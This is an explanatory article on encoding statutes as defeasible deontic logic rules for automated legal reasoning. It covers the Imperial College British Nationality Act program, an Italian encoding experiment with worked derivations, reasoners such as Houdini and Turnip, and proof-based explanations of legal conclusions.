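# Explainability by design in legal coding: encoding statutes for automated reasoning

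## What does it mean to encode a statute and to build in its explanation?

Legal coding translates legal text, usually statutes, into a set of formal rules, called an encoding, that a computer program can apply to the facts of a case. A public authority can use an encoding to work out whether somebody qualifies for a benefit, and a ministry can use one to look for gaps in a bill before it becomes law. Because the program derives each answer from written rules, it can list the rules and facts behind the answer, which supporters call explainability by design. How much of a legal decision this list explains depends on how people chose the rules and described the case before the program ran.

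### What a statute contains

A statute is a law that a legislature has enacted as a text, whereas case law comes from court decisions. Much statutory text consists of definitions. The classic example in this field is the British Nationality Act 1981, a large part of which *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) turned into a computer program. Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. The section attaches a legal status to a list of conditions. Some conditions rest on further definitions ("settled" is defined in section 50), so whoever applies the Act replaces defined terms with their definitions until only undefined ones remain. Some of these refer to plain facts, such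 as a place of birth, while others are vague, such as "good character" or "reasonable excuse".

Drafters often state a general rule first and its exceptions separately. Section 11(1) made certain people British citizens on the day the Act took effect. Section 11(2) excluded some of them, but an "unless" in the same subsection let some of the excluded back in. Conclusions from text like this are defeasible. As Grimmelmann (2022) explains in *Programming Languages and Law*, a defeasible conclusion is valid on present knowledge but fails if an exception turns out to apply. In classical logic, a conclusion that has been proved remains valid whatever one learns later, so logics for legal coding tend to have special mechanisms for exceptions.

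Statutes also impose duties and prohibitions, sometimes only implicitly, and often attach a penalty for breach. Under article 575 of the Italian Criminal Code, whoever causes the death of a person faces at least twenty-one years in prison, but the article does not expressly forbid killing. In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) asked people to encode the article, and one of them added the missing prohibition and made the punishment the consequence of violating it.

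An encoding restates all this as separate rules, each with a conclusion and its conditions, and includes some way to decide which rule prevails in a conflict. For section 1(1), the rule of Sergot and colleagues is roughly that x acquires British citizenship on date y if x was born in the United Kingdom, the birth fell on y, y is no earlier than the start of the Act, and x has a parent who qualifies on y. They deliberately kept close to the wording because the resemblance gives readers more confidence in the program. They still had to add to the text, because the Act does not state when a person covered by section 1(1) becomes a citizen. They assumed that it happens at birth. For a newborn found abandoned in the country, they chose the day of discovery, which they admitted only approximates the Act.

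### The knives sold by telephone

A smaller example from the Italian experiment shows where such choices enter. Article 1470 of the Italian civil code defines a sale as the contract that aims to transfer ownership of a thing, or another right, in exchange for the payment of a price. In the case that Cristani and colleagues paired with it, Celeste sees a television advertisement for knives that supposedly cut through cobblestones and drainpipes. She telephones the company, Marvellous Blade, and offers to buy the set only after testing it herself. The representative agrees and sells her the knives. All the experimenters classified this spoken agreement as a sale.

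Coding the article means choosing formal rules to represent it. A coder might begin with the rule that every sale is a contract, which is how the experiment's guidelines treat the sentence "a sale is a contract". With that rule alone, a program can draw conclusions from the fact that something is a sale, but it can't establish that fact. The coder also needs a rule that an agreement is a sale if it aims to transfer ownership of a thing in exchange for a price. Writing this second rule means deciding that article 1470 lists everything a sale requires, and deciding whether "aims to" refers to what the parties intended or to what their agreement does.

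The classification step is deciding that the facts of the case fall under the terms in the rules. Somebody has to judge that a telephone call, a condition about testing and a set of knives amount to an agreement to transfer a thing for a price. The judgement was easy here, partly because the story already says that Celeste offers to "buy" the set and that the company "sold" it to her, though it mentions no price. In a real dispute, a lawyer might argue that the call produced only a promise to sell if the test went well, and the encoded definition would not settle the point.

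The remaining step is inference. Since this agreement is a sale and every sale is a contract, this agreement is a contract, and the encoding's other rules about contracts apply to it. Any correct program will reach this conclusion from the same rules and classified facts.

A program can document the inference step completely. Its record will also contain the rule about sales and the statement that this agreement is a sale, but not why the coder read article 1470 that way or who decided that the telephone call counted. This omission hardly matters in the knives case. The same experiment included a homicide in which a man, Mario, poisons the brother who has mistreated him for years, and the experimenters reached contradictory conclusions about it. Under the encoded rules, the poison and the premeditation led to life imprisonment. One experimenter argued that the years of abuse amounted to provocation,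 a mitigating circumstance, though probably not one that outweighs premeditation. The experimenters disagreed about which legal descriptions fitted the facts and how much weight each should carry, not about the logic.

The homicide encoding also shows how the boundary between the steps can blur. The coders wrote the classification as a rule that Mario's buying arsenic and poisoning Alberto amounts to premeditation. This rule looks like any other in the encoding, although it comes from the coders and not the legislature.

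### The argument for trust

Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) draw their case for trusting such systems from RegTech, the use of software to help firms comply with regulation. In *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, they write that people can trust a rule-based system's decisions if they understand the reasoning system and ensure that the rules correctly represent the domain. The argument therefore needs one premise about the reasoner and another about the rules, and the evidence one can offer for them is very unequal.

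A reasoner can be justified mathematically, because its designers publish the exact conditions under which it may draw a conclusion, and anyone with the training can check the program against them. The encoded rules have no comparable justification. Sergot and colleagues compared an encoding to the axioms of a mathematical theory. Theorems can be rigorously derived from axioms, but "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". In their own encoding, they had finished their first rules for sections 1(1) and 1(2) when they came to section 1(3), whose application depends on whether a person is already a citizen under one of those two subsections, and they had to rewrite both. Later they reached section 47, by which a child can become legitimate through the parents' subsequent marriage, and had to change "parent" to "parent on a given date" in every rule that contained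 the word. They found these faults by reading further into the Act, and checking the logic would not have revealed them.

Cristani and colleagues rely on tests instead. A coder encodes short cases, decides each one personally, compares that decision with the program's output, and marks any difference for review. This catches slips but is much less effective at catching a sincere misreading, because the same misreading shapes the coder's expected answer. A coder's reading is also never final. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, an assessment by a research project on computational law, points out that only courts or tribunals can decide authoritatively what the Act's concepts mean.

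Neither premise covers the classification step. If someone had entered Celeste's call as a sale when in law it was not one, a sound reasoner with faithful rules would have returned a wrong answer with a clear explanation. A defender could fairly reply that the argument concerns the system and that users are responsible for the facts. But people who receive decisions care about the whole decision, and the trust argument as it stands supports only part of it.

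Many automated decisions now come from machine-learning models, which store what they have learned in numerical weights that nobody can read as reasons. Researchers therefore use separate methods to produce explanations after the fact, known as post hoc explanations. One such method, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the original for cases similar to the one being explained. Another, SHAP, divides responsibility for a prediction among the inputs, so a rejected borrower might learn how much a short credit history lowered the score. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, think such output can be useful to a data engineer but is unlikely to help a layperson understand how a decision was made or what to do about it. A simple model like LIME's may also imitate the original poorly.

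Readable rules both produce the answer and explain it. In the British program, a user could ask whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. When the program prompted for the name of Peter's father, the user could type "why" to see the chain of rules that made the name relevant. When the program confirmed that Peter was a citizen, the user could type "how" to see the rule it had applied and the facts that satisfied it, then type "how" again for any of those facts. Someone who disagrees can point to a line and object that the Act contains no such condition. A critic can't challenge a list of weighted inputs this way, because no weight corresponds to a provision of the law.

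### Two uses of one phrase

Writers on explainability by design do not all mean the same thing by it. Cristani and colleagues use the phrase only in the title of their May 2025 paper, and the September version drops it. They treat the encoding itself as the explanation. They write in the abstract that the mapping from text to rules "implicitly encompasses an explanation of the coded fragments", and they later equate explanations with translations into Defeasible Deontic Logic, a logic of obligations and permissions whose rules can have exceptions. Like a careful paraphrase, the encoding shows what the coder took the statute to mean. This kind of explanation can be given before anyone has made a decision, and it has no particular recipient.

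Huynh and colleagues model the term "Explainability by Design" on Privacy by Design, the principle that engineers should build privacy protection into a system from the outset. They define an explanation as a statement of details or reasons behind a decision that helps its recipient understand the decision and, where necessary, act on it, for example by contesting it. Domain experts first list the explanations that regulations or business needs require, and engineers then build the means of producing them into the system. The two test cases are a bank that rejects a credit card application after consulting a credit reference agency, and a local authority that allocates school places and must respond to parents whose child did not get their first choice. The decision system may well contain an opaque model. *Explainability by design* (Moreau and Huynh, 2022), a short piece for King's College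 London, gives examples of questions that systems should be able to answer, including whether the user consented to the processing of their data and what checks a model went through before deployment. Encoding every relevant statute would not answer either question, because the answers are in an organisation's records.

A system can be explainable in one of these senses but not the other. An authority might run a faithful encoding of its benefits law but send claimants a refusal without reasons, or a printout that only a logician could follow. A school authority might send every family a clear personal letter even though no one has encoded admissions law. Evidence that coders produce readable rules therefore does not show that the people affected get an explanation.

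### From Imperial College to Rules as Code

Scholars were trying to extract the logic of statutes as early as 1924, according to *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language for legislation. In 1957 Layman Allen argued in the *Yale Law Journal* that symbolic logic could help lawyers draft and interpret legal documents. Sergot's group at Imperial College London had Prolog, a language Allen had lacked, in which a program is a set of logical rules. They chose the British Nationality Act because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and too new to have any case law. In July and August 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of its 73 pages without expert legal help. By December a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory was running about 150 of the roughly 500 rules. The group handled vague conditions in the simplest way, by having the program assume that they held and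 give qualified answers, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character."

The Imperial group wrote that they had not tackled the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning, but critics attacked that broader ambition anyway. Philip Leith, whose critique *Formalizing Privacy Laws for License Generation and Data Repository Decision Automation* (2019) summarises, rejected the idea of a "clear rule of law" and argued that legal expert systems cannot predict real judicial outcomes, because so much of what determines them lies outside the legislation. This is a serious objection to a program that claims to predict judges' decisions. It has less force against one that applies a text to undisputed facts, which is closer to what the Imperial group claimed. Industry did not adopt the approach, which *Catala* attributes to the difficulty of translating law into code and a social gap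 between lawyers and computer specialists.

The revival came from governments. In 2018 a New Zealand team called Better Rules brought legislative drafters, policy specialists and software developers together for three weeks to encode two Acts, one on rebates of local property taxes and one on holidays. The team also coined the term Rules as Code, according to *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper (Mohun and Roberts, 2020). Sergot and colleagues had translated a finished Act from outside government. Under Rules as Code the state publishes an official version that machines can execute, ideally written alongside the legal text, so that agencies and companies don't each have to make their own. Lawmakers would then be responsible for the coding, which raises questions the Imperial group never had to face, such as what legal status the code has and who corrects it when it departs from the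 text. Mohun and Roberts left both open. They thought the approach best suited to prescriptive rules that people apply repeatedly, and in 2020 they knew of no government that had embedded it on a large scale.

Governments are mostly still at the trial stage. News.at's *Law as Code* (2026) describes a resolution on the Austrian National Council's agenda for 15 October 2026 that would ask the government for a report on publishing laws as text and code together. Germany has gone further, and Hesse's *Gesetze als Programmcode* (2026) reports that its federal, state and local governments plan a three-year trial from early 2027. The trial will draw on experience from Thuringia, where officials have been testing a combination of rule-based logic and AI on building permits since October 2025 and have checked several dozen applications. Under the German plan, software would apply rules that leave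 no room for judgement, and human officials would handle discretionary cases.

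## How is a legal text turned into rules a machine can apply?

The Imperial College group could write most of the British Nationality Act as definitions. A criminal code also contains prohibitions, penalties and circumstances that change a penalty, so its coders need a formal language that can express all of these. Cristani, Governatori and their co-authors used Defeasible Deontic Logic (DDL), where "deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions.

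An encoding in DDL has three parts: a set of facts F, a set of rules R, and a superiority relation, written >, which lists pairs of rules and which one prevails in each. Each rule has the "if … then" form that *Deontic Meta-Rules* (Olivieri, Governatori and colleagues, 2022) attributes to legal norms in general. The building blocks are atoms, basic statements that are true or false, such as "is a person". A literal is an atom or its negation.

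### Rules with exceptions

DDL has three kinds of rule, which *Houdini (unchained)* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with cats. A strict rule (→) has no exceptions, as in "every cat is a mammal". A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless a contrary rule prevents it, as in "cats typically eat birds". A defeater (⇝) can only block a conclusion. For example, a cat that has just fed might not eat birds. Writing this as a defeater stops the program from concluding that the cat eats birds, but does not let it conclude the opposite.

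Suppose a second defeasible rule is that domestic cats do not eat birds, and Sylvester is a domestic cat. Both rules apply to him, and their conclusions conflict. DDL is a sceptical logic, so the program concludes neither that Sylvester eats birds nor that he doesn't. To resolve the conflict, the coder adds a superiority statement that the rule about domestic cats prevails over the general one. Lawyers do the same when they read a special provision as an exception to a general one.

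The exact test for proving a plain statement, one without any duty or permission in it, has two routes. The statement may simply be a fact. Otherwise, its opposite must not be a fact, at least one strict or defeasible rule for it must be applicable, and every rule for the opposite must be either discarded or weaker than some applicable rule for the statement. A rule is applicable when the program has proved all its conditions, and the program discards a rule when it has shown that at least one condition can't be proved. In symbols, a proof may contain +∂_C l when:

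```
l ∈ F,  or

∼l ∉ F   and
∃β ∈ R_C[l]:   β is strict or defeasible, and applicable   and
∀γ ∈ R_C[∼l]:  γ is discarded,  or
               ∃ζ ∈ R_C[l]:  ζ is applicable and ζ > γ
```

Here +∂ means "proved, allowing for exceptions", and −∂ means "shown to be unprovable". The letter C marks plain statements, which the literature calls constitutive. The opposite of l is written ∼l, and R_C[l] is the set of constitutive rules whose conclusion is l.

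One rule can support a conclusion while a different rule overcomes an objection to it. *Extraction of Defeasible Proofs as Explanations*, by Pasetto, Cristani and colleagues, gives the example of a taxonomist who sees a platypus for the first time. Its milk, fur and warm blood suggest a mammal, but its eggs, venomous spurs and duck-like bill suggest otherwise. The taxonomist ranks milk above eggs, fur above venom, and warm blood above the bill. No single mammalian trait outweighs all the contrary evidence, but each contrary trait ranks below one of the mammalian traits, so the platypus counts as a mammal. In law, several provisions can jointly support a result in the same way.

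### Duties, permissions and penalties

DDL marks rules that create a duty with O, for obligation, and rules that grant a permission with P. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. Cristani and colleagues give the example of a traffic rule that drivers must not make a U-turn at traffic lights unless a sign permits it.

```
AtTrafficLight ⇒O ¬UTurn
UTurnSign ⇒P UTurn
```

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) explains why the exception has to be a permission. If a coder wrote it as an obligation and ranked it above the prohibition, every driver who saw the sign would have to turn around.

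The test for proving an obligation resembles the one for plain statements, with two important differences. Permission rules for the opposite count as objections, as do obligation rules. And only a stronger obligation rule can overcome an objection, because a permission can't bring a duty back into force. A proof may contain +∂_O l when:

```
∃β ∈ R_O[l, i]:  β is strict or defeasible, and applicable at i   and
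∀γ ∈ R_O[∼l, j] ∪ R_P[∼l]:  γ is discarded,  or
                            ∃ζ ∈ R_O[l, k]:  ζ is applicable at k and ζ > γ
```

The letters i, j and k give a literal's position in a repair chain, which the next paragraphs explain. At a light with a sign, the permission rule is applicable and no stronger obligation rule exists, so the program can't prove the prohibition, even if the coder writes no superiority statement. But under the 2012 conditions for permissions, the program can prove that the driver has express permission only if the coder ranks the permission rule above the prohibition. Without that ranking, the turn is permitted only in the sense that no provable rule prohibits it, which Governatori and colleagues call weak permission.

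A coder could also leave out the separate rule for the exception and write "at a light and no sign" as the condition of the prohibition. The two versions agree when the case description mentions a sign or rules one out, but differ when it does neither. With the negated condition, the program must prove that there was no sign before it can apply the prohibition, so a missing fact favours the driver. With a separate exception, the prohibition applies until somebody establishes that there was a sign. The word "unless" in a statute doesn't settle which of these the legislature wanted, and the choice works like a rule about the burden of proof.

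Penalties need a further device, because they concern what must happen after somebody has broken a rule. In DDL a duty can be in force while its content is false, and this is simply a violation. A repair chain, written with the sign ⊗, lists an obligation followed by the one that takes effect if the first is violated. Governatori and colleagues apply it to section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which prohibits credit activities without a licence:

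```
r1:  ⇒O ¬CreditActivity ⊗ 2000CivilPenaltyUnits
r2:  CreditLicence ⇒P CreditActivity
r2 > r1
```

The first rule has no conditions, so it applies to everyone by default. To reach position i in a chain, the program must prove, for every earlier element c, that c is obligatory (+∂_O c) and that the opposite of c holds (+∂_C ∼c). A lender with no licence who engages in credit activity therefore owes the penalty. For a licensed lender, the permission defeats the prohibition, so there is no violation to repair.

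Chains also affect who counts as having complied. In another of their examples, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5 per cent interest, or else 10 per cent. If a coder writes these as three separate rules, a customer who pays late with 10 per cent interest has violated two of them. If the coder writes one chain, the customer has complied, though to a lower degree than by paying on time. This suits a contract that charges for lateness but suits criminal law badly, since a murderer who serves the sentence would then have complied, to a lower degree, with the law on homicide. This result doesn't change which penalties a program derives, but it matters if anyone uses the encoding to measure compliance.

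### From sentences to rules

The method of Cristani and colleagues has three phases. In the first, a coder encodes the legal text, which they call the normative background. The coder writes strict rules for definitions, obligation and permission rules for the law's commands, superiority statements for conflicts, and plain defeasible rules for the physics, biology and elementary social facts that a statute takes for granted. In the second phase, a coder turns scenarios, which are short case descriptions, into facts and rules in the same vocabulary. In the third, the coder's own decisions are compared with the program's, and the encoding passes if there are no differences.

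At a workshop before the experiment, the participants received five guidelines for the first two phases:

- An adjective that narrows a noun joins the noun in a single atom, so "divorced spouse" becomes `divorced_spouse`.
- A sentence built on "to be" or "to become" is a definition and becomes a strict rule, as in `sale → contract`.
- Any other verb forms one atom with its subject and complements, as in `Mario_buys_Arsenic`.
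- A word of obligation or permission stays attached to the phrase it governs. A punishment becomes a later element of a repair chain, with a separate rule for its duration, and a general duty becomes a rule without conditions.
- A conditional sentence becomes a defeasible rule, even when only a verb such as "causes" or "generates" implies the condition.

These guidelines keep the encoding close to the grammar of the text. This makes it easier to validate, since, as Libal (2023) observes in *Legal linguistic templates and the tension between legal knowledge representation and reasoning*, a formal version is harder to validate the further it departs from the original. But a program still lacks the connections that a reader supplies. To a reasoner, `divorced_spouse` is an unbroken string with no relation to `spouse`, and a rule about former spouses won't apply to it unless the coder writes another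 rule linking the terms. Cristani and colleagues don't present the guidelines as a method of automatic translation, and their participants still produced different encodings. One cause was that legal prose expresses duties in many ways, and phrases such as "is entitled to" or "is responsible for" can mean different things in different contexts.

They also name two risks in the method. The first is that coders use different words for one concept. A large body of law needs a team, and one member may write `vehicle` where another writes `car`. Even a single coder can forget that two terms are synonyms, or create a new atom where the negation of an existing one would do. They recommend following the guidelines above, keeping a glossary with one agreed term for each group of synonyms, and repeating the coding and testing until the errors fall below an acceptable level.

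The second risk is that coders leave out conditions they find obvious. A human reader knows that a rule against running in a quiet area doesn't apply to someone who can't run, but a program will not exclude wheelchair users unless a coder has written down that they do not run. A glossary would not help because the missing condition does not appear in the statute. Cristani and colleagues suggest assigning particular team members to look for such gaps by observing real situations.

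Private law brings a complication that criminal law mostly avoids. According to Cristani and colleagues, its scenarios call for meta-rules, which are rules that contain other rules. They don't spell out the reason, but presumably it is that a contract creates new rules for its parties. Olivieri and colleagues explain the general need with a company policy under which information is confidential if disclosing it would harm the company:

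```
(Disclose(x) → HarmInterests) → Confidential(x)
```

The condition of this rule is itself a rule. The "if … then" of classical logic would fail here, because it makes "if A then B" true whenever A is false, so all undisclosed information would count as confidential. A meta-rule can also prevent rules from existing. Olivieri and colleagues cite article 27 of the Italian constitution, under which no legal norm may prescribe the death penalty. They allow only one level of nesting, so a meta-rule can contain rules but not other meta-rules, partly because deeper nesting is rare in practice and partly because it might require too much computation.

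### The poisoned brother

Under article 575 of the Italian Criminal Code, as Cristani and colleagues present it, the minimum of twenty-one years for homicide gives way to life imprisonment if the offender used poison or other insidious means, or acted with premeditation. One participant's encoding follows, with labels added for reference and one spelling used for each atom:

```
basic:   ⇒O ¬death ⊗ basic_punishment
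length:  basic_punishment ⇒ imprisonment := 21 years
poison:  poisonous_means ⇒O ¬death ⊗ life_imprisonment
premed:  premeditation ⇒O ¬death ⊗ life_imprisonment
```

The `basic` rule has no conditions because the article applies to "whoever" causes a death. The rule's chain begins with the prohibition, which is unstated in the article, followed by the punishment as the repair.

In the scenario, Alberto and Mario have lived together since their parents died. Alberto patronises Mario, makes him do the housework and mocks his clumsiness. After many years Alberto falls ill and loses the use of his legs, and his abuse gets worse, with fits of rage and insults. A few weeks later Mario buys a bottle of arsenic and mixes it into his brother's food, and Alberto dies within three days. The encoded case contains nine facts:

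```
Alberto                     wheelchair_Alberto
Mario                       rage_Alberto_Mario
living_together             Mario_buys_Arsenic
Alberto_mistreats_Mario     Mario_poisons_Alberto
ill_Alberto
```

Three further rules share the same four conditions: the two brothers, the purchase and the poisoning. Their respective conclusions are that a death occurred, that the means were poisonous, and that there was premeditation. Cristani and colleagues report that Mario must receive life imprisonment, but they do not print the steps. The derivation below applies their published definitions literally to the printed rules, but it is not theirs.

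1. The four conditions are facts, and no rule concludes the opposite of death, poisonous means or premeditation. All three are proved: +∂_C death, +∂_C poisonous_means, +∂_C premeditation.
2. The `basic` rule has no conditions, so it is applicable at the first position of its chain. No rule requires or permits a death, so the prohibition is in force: +∂_O ¬death.
3. The prohibition is in force and a death has occurred, so `basic` is applicable at its second position. No rule concludes ¬basic_punishment, which gives +∂_O basic_punishment.
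4. The conditions of `poison` and `premed` hold, and the same violation moves both rules to their second position. No rule concludes ¬life_imprisonment, which gives +∂_O life_imprisonment.
5. The `length` rule requires basic_punishment as a plain statement. The program has proved only that the punishment is obligatory. It isn't a fact and no constitutive rule concludes it, so −∂_C basic_punishment follows. The program discards the rule and assigns no length.

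The reported life sentence follows from the rules, but so does the ordinary penalty. The two penalties are different atoms, and neither is the negation of the other, so they do not conflict in the logic. Adding `poison > basic` would change nothing, because superiority matters only between rules with opposite conclusions.

The article makes life imprisonment the penalty in aggravated cases and does not add it to the ordinary penalty. This weighs against defending the result on the grounds that a life sentence is hardly shorter than twenty-one years, so both duties could be met at once. The encoding makes that defence even harder, because the `length` rule turns a minimum of twenty-one years into exactly twenty-one. In the fifth step, the `length` rule could be read as a definition of what the basic punishment consists of, which applies once a court has imposed it. On that reading the rule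 is sound, but it doesn't help a judge decide which sentence to impose.

Cristani and colleagues describe the coding of exceptions as a process of two steps, in which the coder first writes each exception as though it were a primary rule. The printed `poison` and `premed` rules are the product of that first step. What they lack is a rule that sets the ordinary penalty aside, which the Australian credit example has in its permission for licence holders. One added rule, one superiority statement and a corrected condition are enough:

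```
replace:  O life_imprisonment ⇒P ¬basic_punishment
replace > basic
length:   O basic_punishment ⇒ imprisonment := 21 years
```

With these changes, the fourth step makes the `replace` rule applicable. This rule permits the opposite of basic_punishment, and no stronger obligation rule overcomes it, so the third step fails and the ordinary penalty is no longer obligatory. The corrected `length` rule requires an obligation, so it does not apply, and Mario's only penalty is life imprisonment. If a killer had neither used poison nor planned the act, the program would discard `poison`, `premed` and `replace`, and the ordinary penalty of twenty-one years would apply. Both corrections are necessary. If a coder corrected only `length`, the program would give Mario both life imprisonment and twenty-one years.

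When comparing the decisions in the method's third phase, the coder would catch the fault only by checking that the output contains the expected life imprisonment and no other penalty. A coder who checks only that life imprisonment appears will mark the printed rules as a pass.

Cristani and colleagues describe in two different ways when the second obligation in a chain takes effect. In their prose, it takes effect if the first obligation is violated or if the program cannot prove compliance with it. Their formal definition requires proof of the violation. For example, the description of a bicycle theft would probably not mention anybody's death, so the program could not prove that nobody had died. Under the prose version, the thief would owe the penalty for homicide.

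The atom `death` is another weakness. The article punishes whoever causes a death. Under the guideline on verbs, the atom would include both the subject and the verb, but the participant dropped them. Alberto was already seriously ill, and if he had died of his illness and a coder had recorded `death`, the `basic` rule would still have called for punishment. The atoms also don't identify the person who must be punished.

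Five of the nine facts play no part in the derivation: the shared home, the mistreatment, the illness, the wheelchair and the rage. Some of them mattered to the experimenter who saw provocation in the long abuse. Cristani and colleagues report that, in this person's view, the provocation would probably balance the use of poison but not outweigh premeditation. DDL can express this view. The coder would add a rule that concludes provocation from the mistreatment and the rage, and then:

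```
provoked:  provocation ⇒P ¬life_imprisonment
premed > provoked
```

The coder would leave `poison` and `provoked` unranked because they balance each other. Mario would still receive a life sentence, because `premed` applies and is stronger than `provoked`. But if he had poisoned his brother on impulse, no rule would overcome `provoked`, the program could not prove that life imprisonment is obligatory, and the ordinary penalty would apply. The experimenter's reading therefore changes the legal description of the case but not necessarily the sentence.

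### Formats and reasoners

Coders need a format for storing and exchanging such rules, and software to apply them. LegalRuleML is a format based on XML, a common way of labelling the parts of a document so that programs can process them. Its official standard is the *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (OASIS Open, 2021). The OASIS consortium designed the format to capture the logical structure of legal rules, including features specific to legal norms. It does not depend on one logic, and organisations that use different reasoners can exchange encodings in it. Cristani and colleagues wrote their rules directly in DDL because LegalRuleML is wordier and harder to read, though they acknowledge that editing tools for it exist and might make coding easier.

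Houdini, the reasoner in their experiment, is a web application written in Java. The 2022 version handled only plain statements. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2023), in *The architecture of a reasoning system for Defeasible Deontic Logic*, describe a successor that also works out which obligations, permissions and prohibitions are in force. A user types in or uploads facts, rules and superiority statements, and the program checks their syntax. It then works forward from the facts. Whenever it proves a literal, it removes that literal from the conditions of every rule that contains it. Once a rule has no conditions left, the program checks whether any rule for the opposite conclusion blocks it. It repeats this until a complete pass adds nothing new, then displays everything it has proved and refuted, with plain statements, obligations and permissions listed separately. For the printed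 homicide rules, a coder who read the whole list of obligations would find both penalties.

The computation takes little time, and Governatori and colleagues showed that it grows only in proportion to the size of the encoding. Most of the work in legal coding is therefore the coder's, about two hours a page in the Italian experiment.

Turnip is another implementation of DDL, and *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) mentions its use for modelling traffic rules. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, used it to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act because it has symbols for legal duties, which appear often in the Act. A coder writes [O] for an obligation and [P] for a permission. [F], for a prohibition, is short for an obligation not to do something, and [E], for an exemption, is short for a permission not to do something. The symbol >> states that one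 rule prevails over another. Turnip can also calculate with dates, so a rule can test whether seventy years have passed since a work's publication. Other languages for coding law include Catala and s(CASP), a relative of Prolog.

Unlike a bare list of rules, a Turnip file must define every term before a rule can use it, usually with a short description in plain language. In the Italian encoding's printed rules, the participant's chain ends in `basic_punishment`, but the rule that sets the length begins with `basic_punishement`. A program treats these as unrelated atoms, so the length rule would have failed for that reason alone. Capitalization also varies, with `death` in the statute's rules and `Death` in the scenario's. In Turnip the misspelt atom would have had no definition, so the coder could have found the error before running any cases. Requiring definitions would not have revealed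 the missing `replace` rule, because every term in the faulty encoding could have been defined.

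## What explanation can encoded rules give for a decision?

A person who receives a decision may ask why the program reached it or why it did not reach the one they wanted. Listing the rules and facts that the program used answers the first question. The second is harder because the program searched for a derivation of the conclusion they wanted and found none. Legal coding systems differ in how they handle such failures and in how easily a reader can trace a rule back to the statute.

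### Why and why not at the traffic lights

A proof trace is the record of rules and facts from which a reasoner derived a conclusion. In DDL, a reasoner can produce such a record for a failure as well as for a success. The U-turn rules, here with labels, are small enough to work through completely:

```
ban:    AtTrafficLight ⇒O ¬UTurn
allow:  UTurnSign ⇒P UTurn
```

The 2012 paper by Governatori and colleagues sets the following condition for proving an express permission to do q:

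```
P q ∈ F,  or

O ∼q ∉ F  and  ¬P q ∉ F   and
∃r ∈ R_P[q]:   r is applicable   and
∀s ∈ R_O[∼q]:  s is discarded,  or
               ∃t ∈ R[q]:  t is applicable and t > s
```

An action q is permitted if the permission is a fact. Otherwise, the facts must not rule it out, some permission rule for q must apply, and an applicable rule for q must outrank every obligation rule for the opposite that the program has not discarded. Permission rules for the opposite don't count as objections, because a driver may be permitted both to turn and not to turn.

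DDL's designers derive the test for failure from the test for success by reversing each part, so that "all" becomes "some" and "proved" becomes "refuted". As a result, a reasoner can record −∂_P q, meaning that it has shown the permission to be unprovable, only if the permission is not a fact and at least one of these reasons holds:

- The facts contain a prohibition of q, or a statement that q is not permitted.
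- The program has discarded every permission rule for q.
- An obligation rule for the opposite of q applies, and no applicable rule for q outranks it.

Each of these can serve as an answer to "why not?". Applied to a driver at the lights, the conditions give the following results.

| Case | Does the program prove a prohibition? | Does it prove an express permission? |
|---|---|---|
| No sign on record | Yes: `ban` applies, and the program discards `allow` for lack of a sign | No: it has discarded the only permission rule |
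| Sign, no superiority statement | No: `allow` applies, and no obligation rule outranks it | No: `ban` applies, and no rule for turning outranks it |
| Sign, `allow > ban` | No: `allow` applies, and no obligation rule outranks it | Yes: `allow` applies and outranks `ban` |
| Sign, `ban > allow` | Yes: `ban` applies and outranks `allow` | No: `ban` applies, and no rule for turning outranks it |

If no sign is on record, the driver learns which fact is missing and could bring a photograph. If there is a sign but no superiority statement, more evidence about the junction will not help. The answer is "no" both to whether the turn is prohibited and to whether it is expressly permitted, because each rule blocks the other. The turn is only weakly permitted, since no prohibition can be proved, so a rule that requires express permission, such as a clause in an insurance policy, would not apply. Only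 the coder can resolve the conflict, by adding `allow > ban`.

The last row shows what happens if a coder ranks the rules in the wrong order. The trace would include the ranking, so a driver could object that the word "unless" gives priority to the sign. Without the trace, the driver would see only the conclusion that the turn was illegal. As in the knives case, though, the trace would omit the coder's reasons and any judgement about the facts, such as whether a sign half hidden by a branch counted.

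Occasionally DDL can answer neither question. Governatori and colleagues mention rules that depend on themselves, such as a rule that a duty exists if that same duty exists. The program can then neither prove nor refute the duty, so it cannot give a reason.

A list of conclusions like the one Houdini displays shows that a prohibition holds, but it is not yet a trace, because a reader has to work out from the encoding which rules produced the prohibition and which ones failed. This takes a minute for two traffic rules but would take much longer for a whole act.

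### Explanations that survive new facts

A complete trace may be too long to be useful, and a short explanation may stop being true when another fact is added. For example, Australian law generally lets people keep spent convictions to themselves, so someone might correctly be told that they need not disclose an old conviction because it is spent. That explanation may no longer hold if they are dealing with a body covered by an exception in the Crimes Act 1914, which applies to certain bodies that the law requires or permits to collect information about people who work, or seek to work, with children.

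*Stable Normative Explanations* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to motivate a stricter standard. It defines an explanation of a legal conclusion as a set of facts from which the encoding proves that conclusion. The set may include only statements that no rule in the encoding could conclude or refute, so an explanation can't include what the law is supposed to decide. An explanation is stable if the conclusion remains provable no matter which consistent facts are added. In a weaker version, the conclusion has to remain provable only when the added facts are obligations and permissions. The idea extends earlier work by Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2022) on stable explanations outside the law.

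Their worked example extends the Australian credit licence rules with an exception for employees and rules about insolvency:

```
γ:  ⇒O ¬creditActivity ⊗ civilPenalty
δ:  creditLicense ⇒P creditActivity
ε:  actsOnBehalfPrincipal, principalCreditLicense ⇒P creditActivity
ζ:  O banned ⇒O ¬creditActivity
η:  insolvent ⇒O banned
θ:  O pay, ¬pay ⇒C insolvent
```

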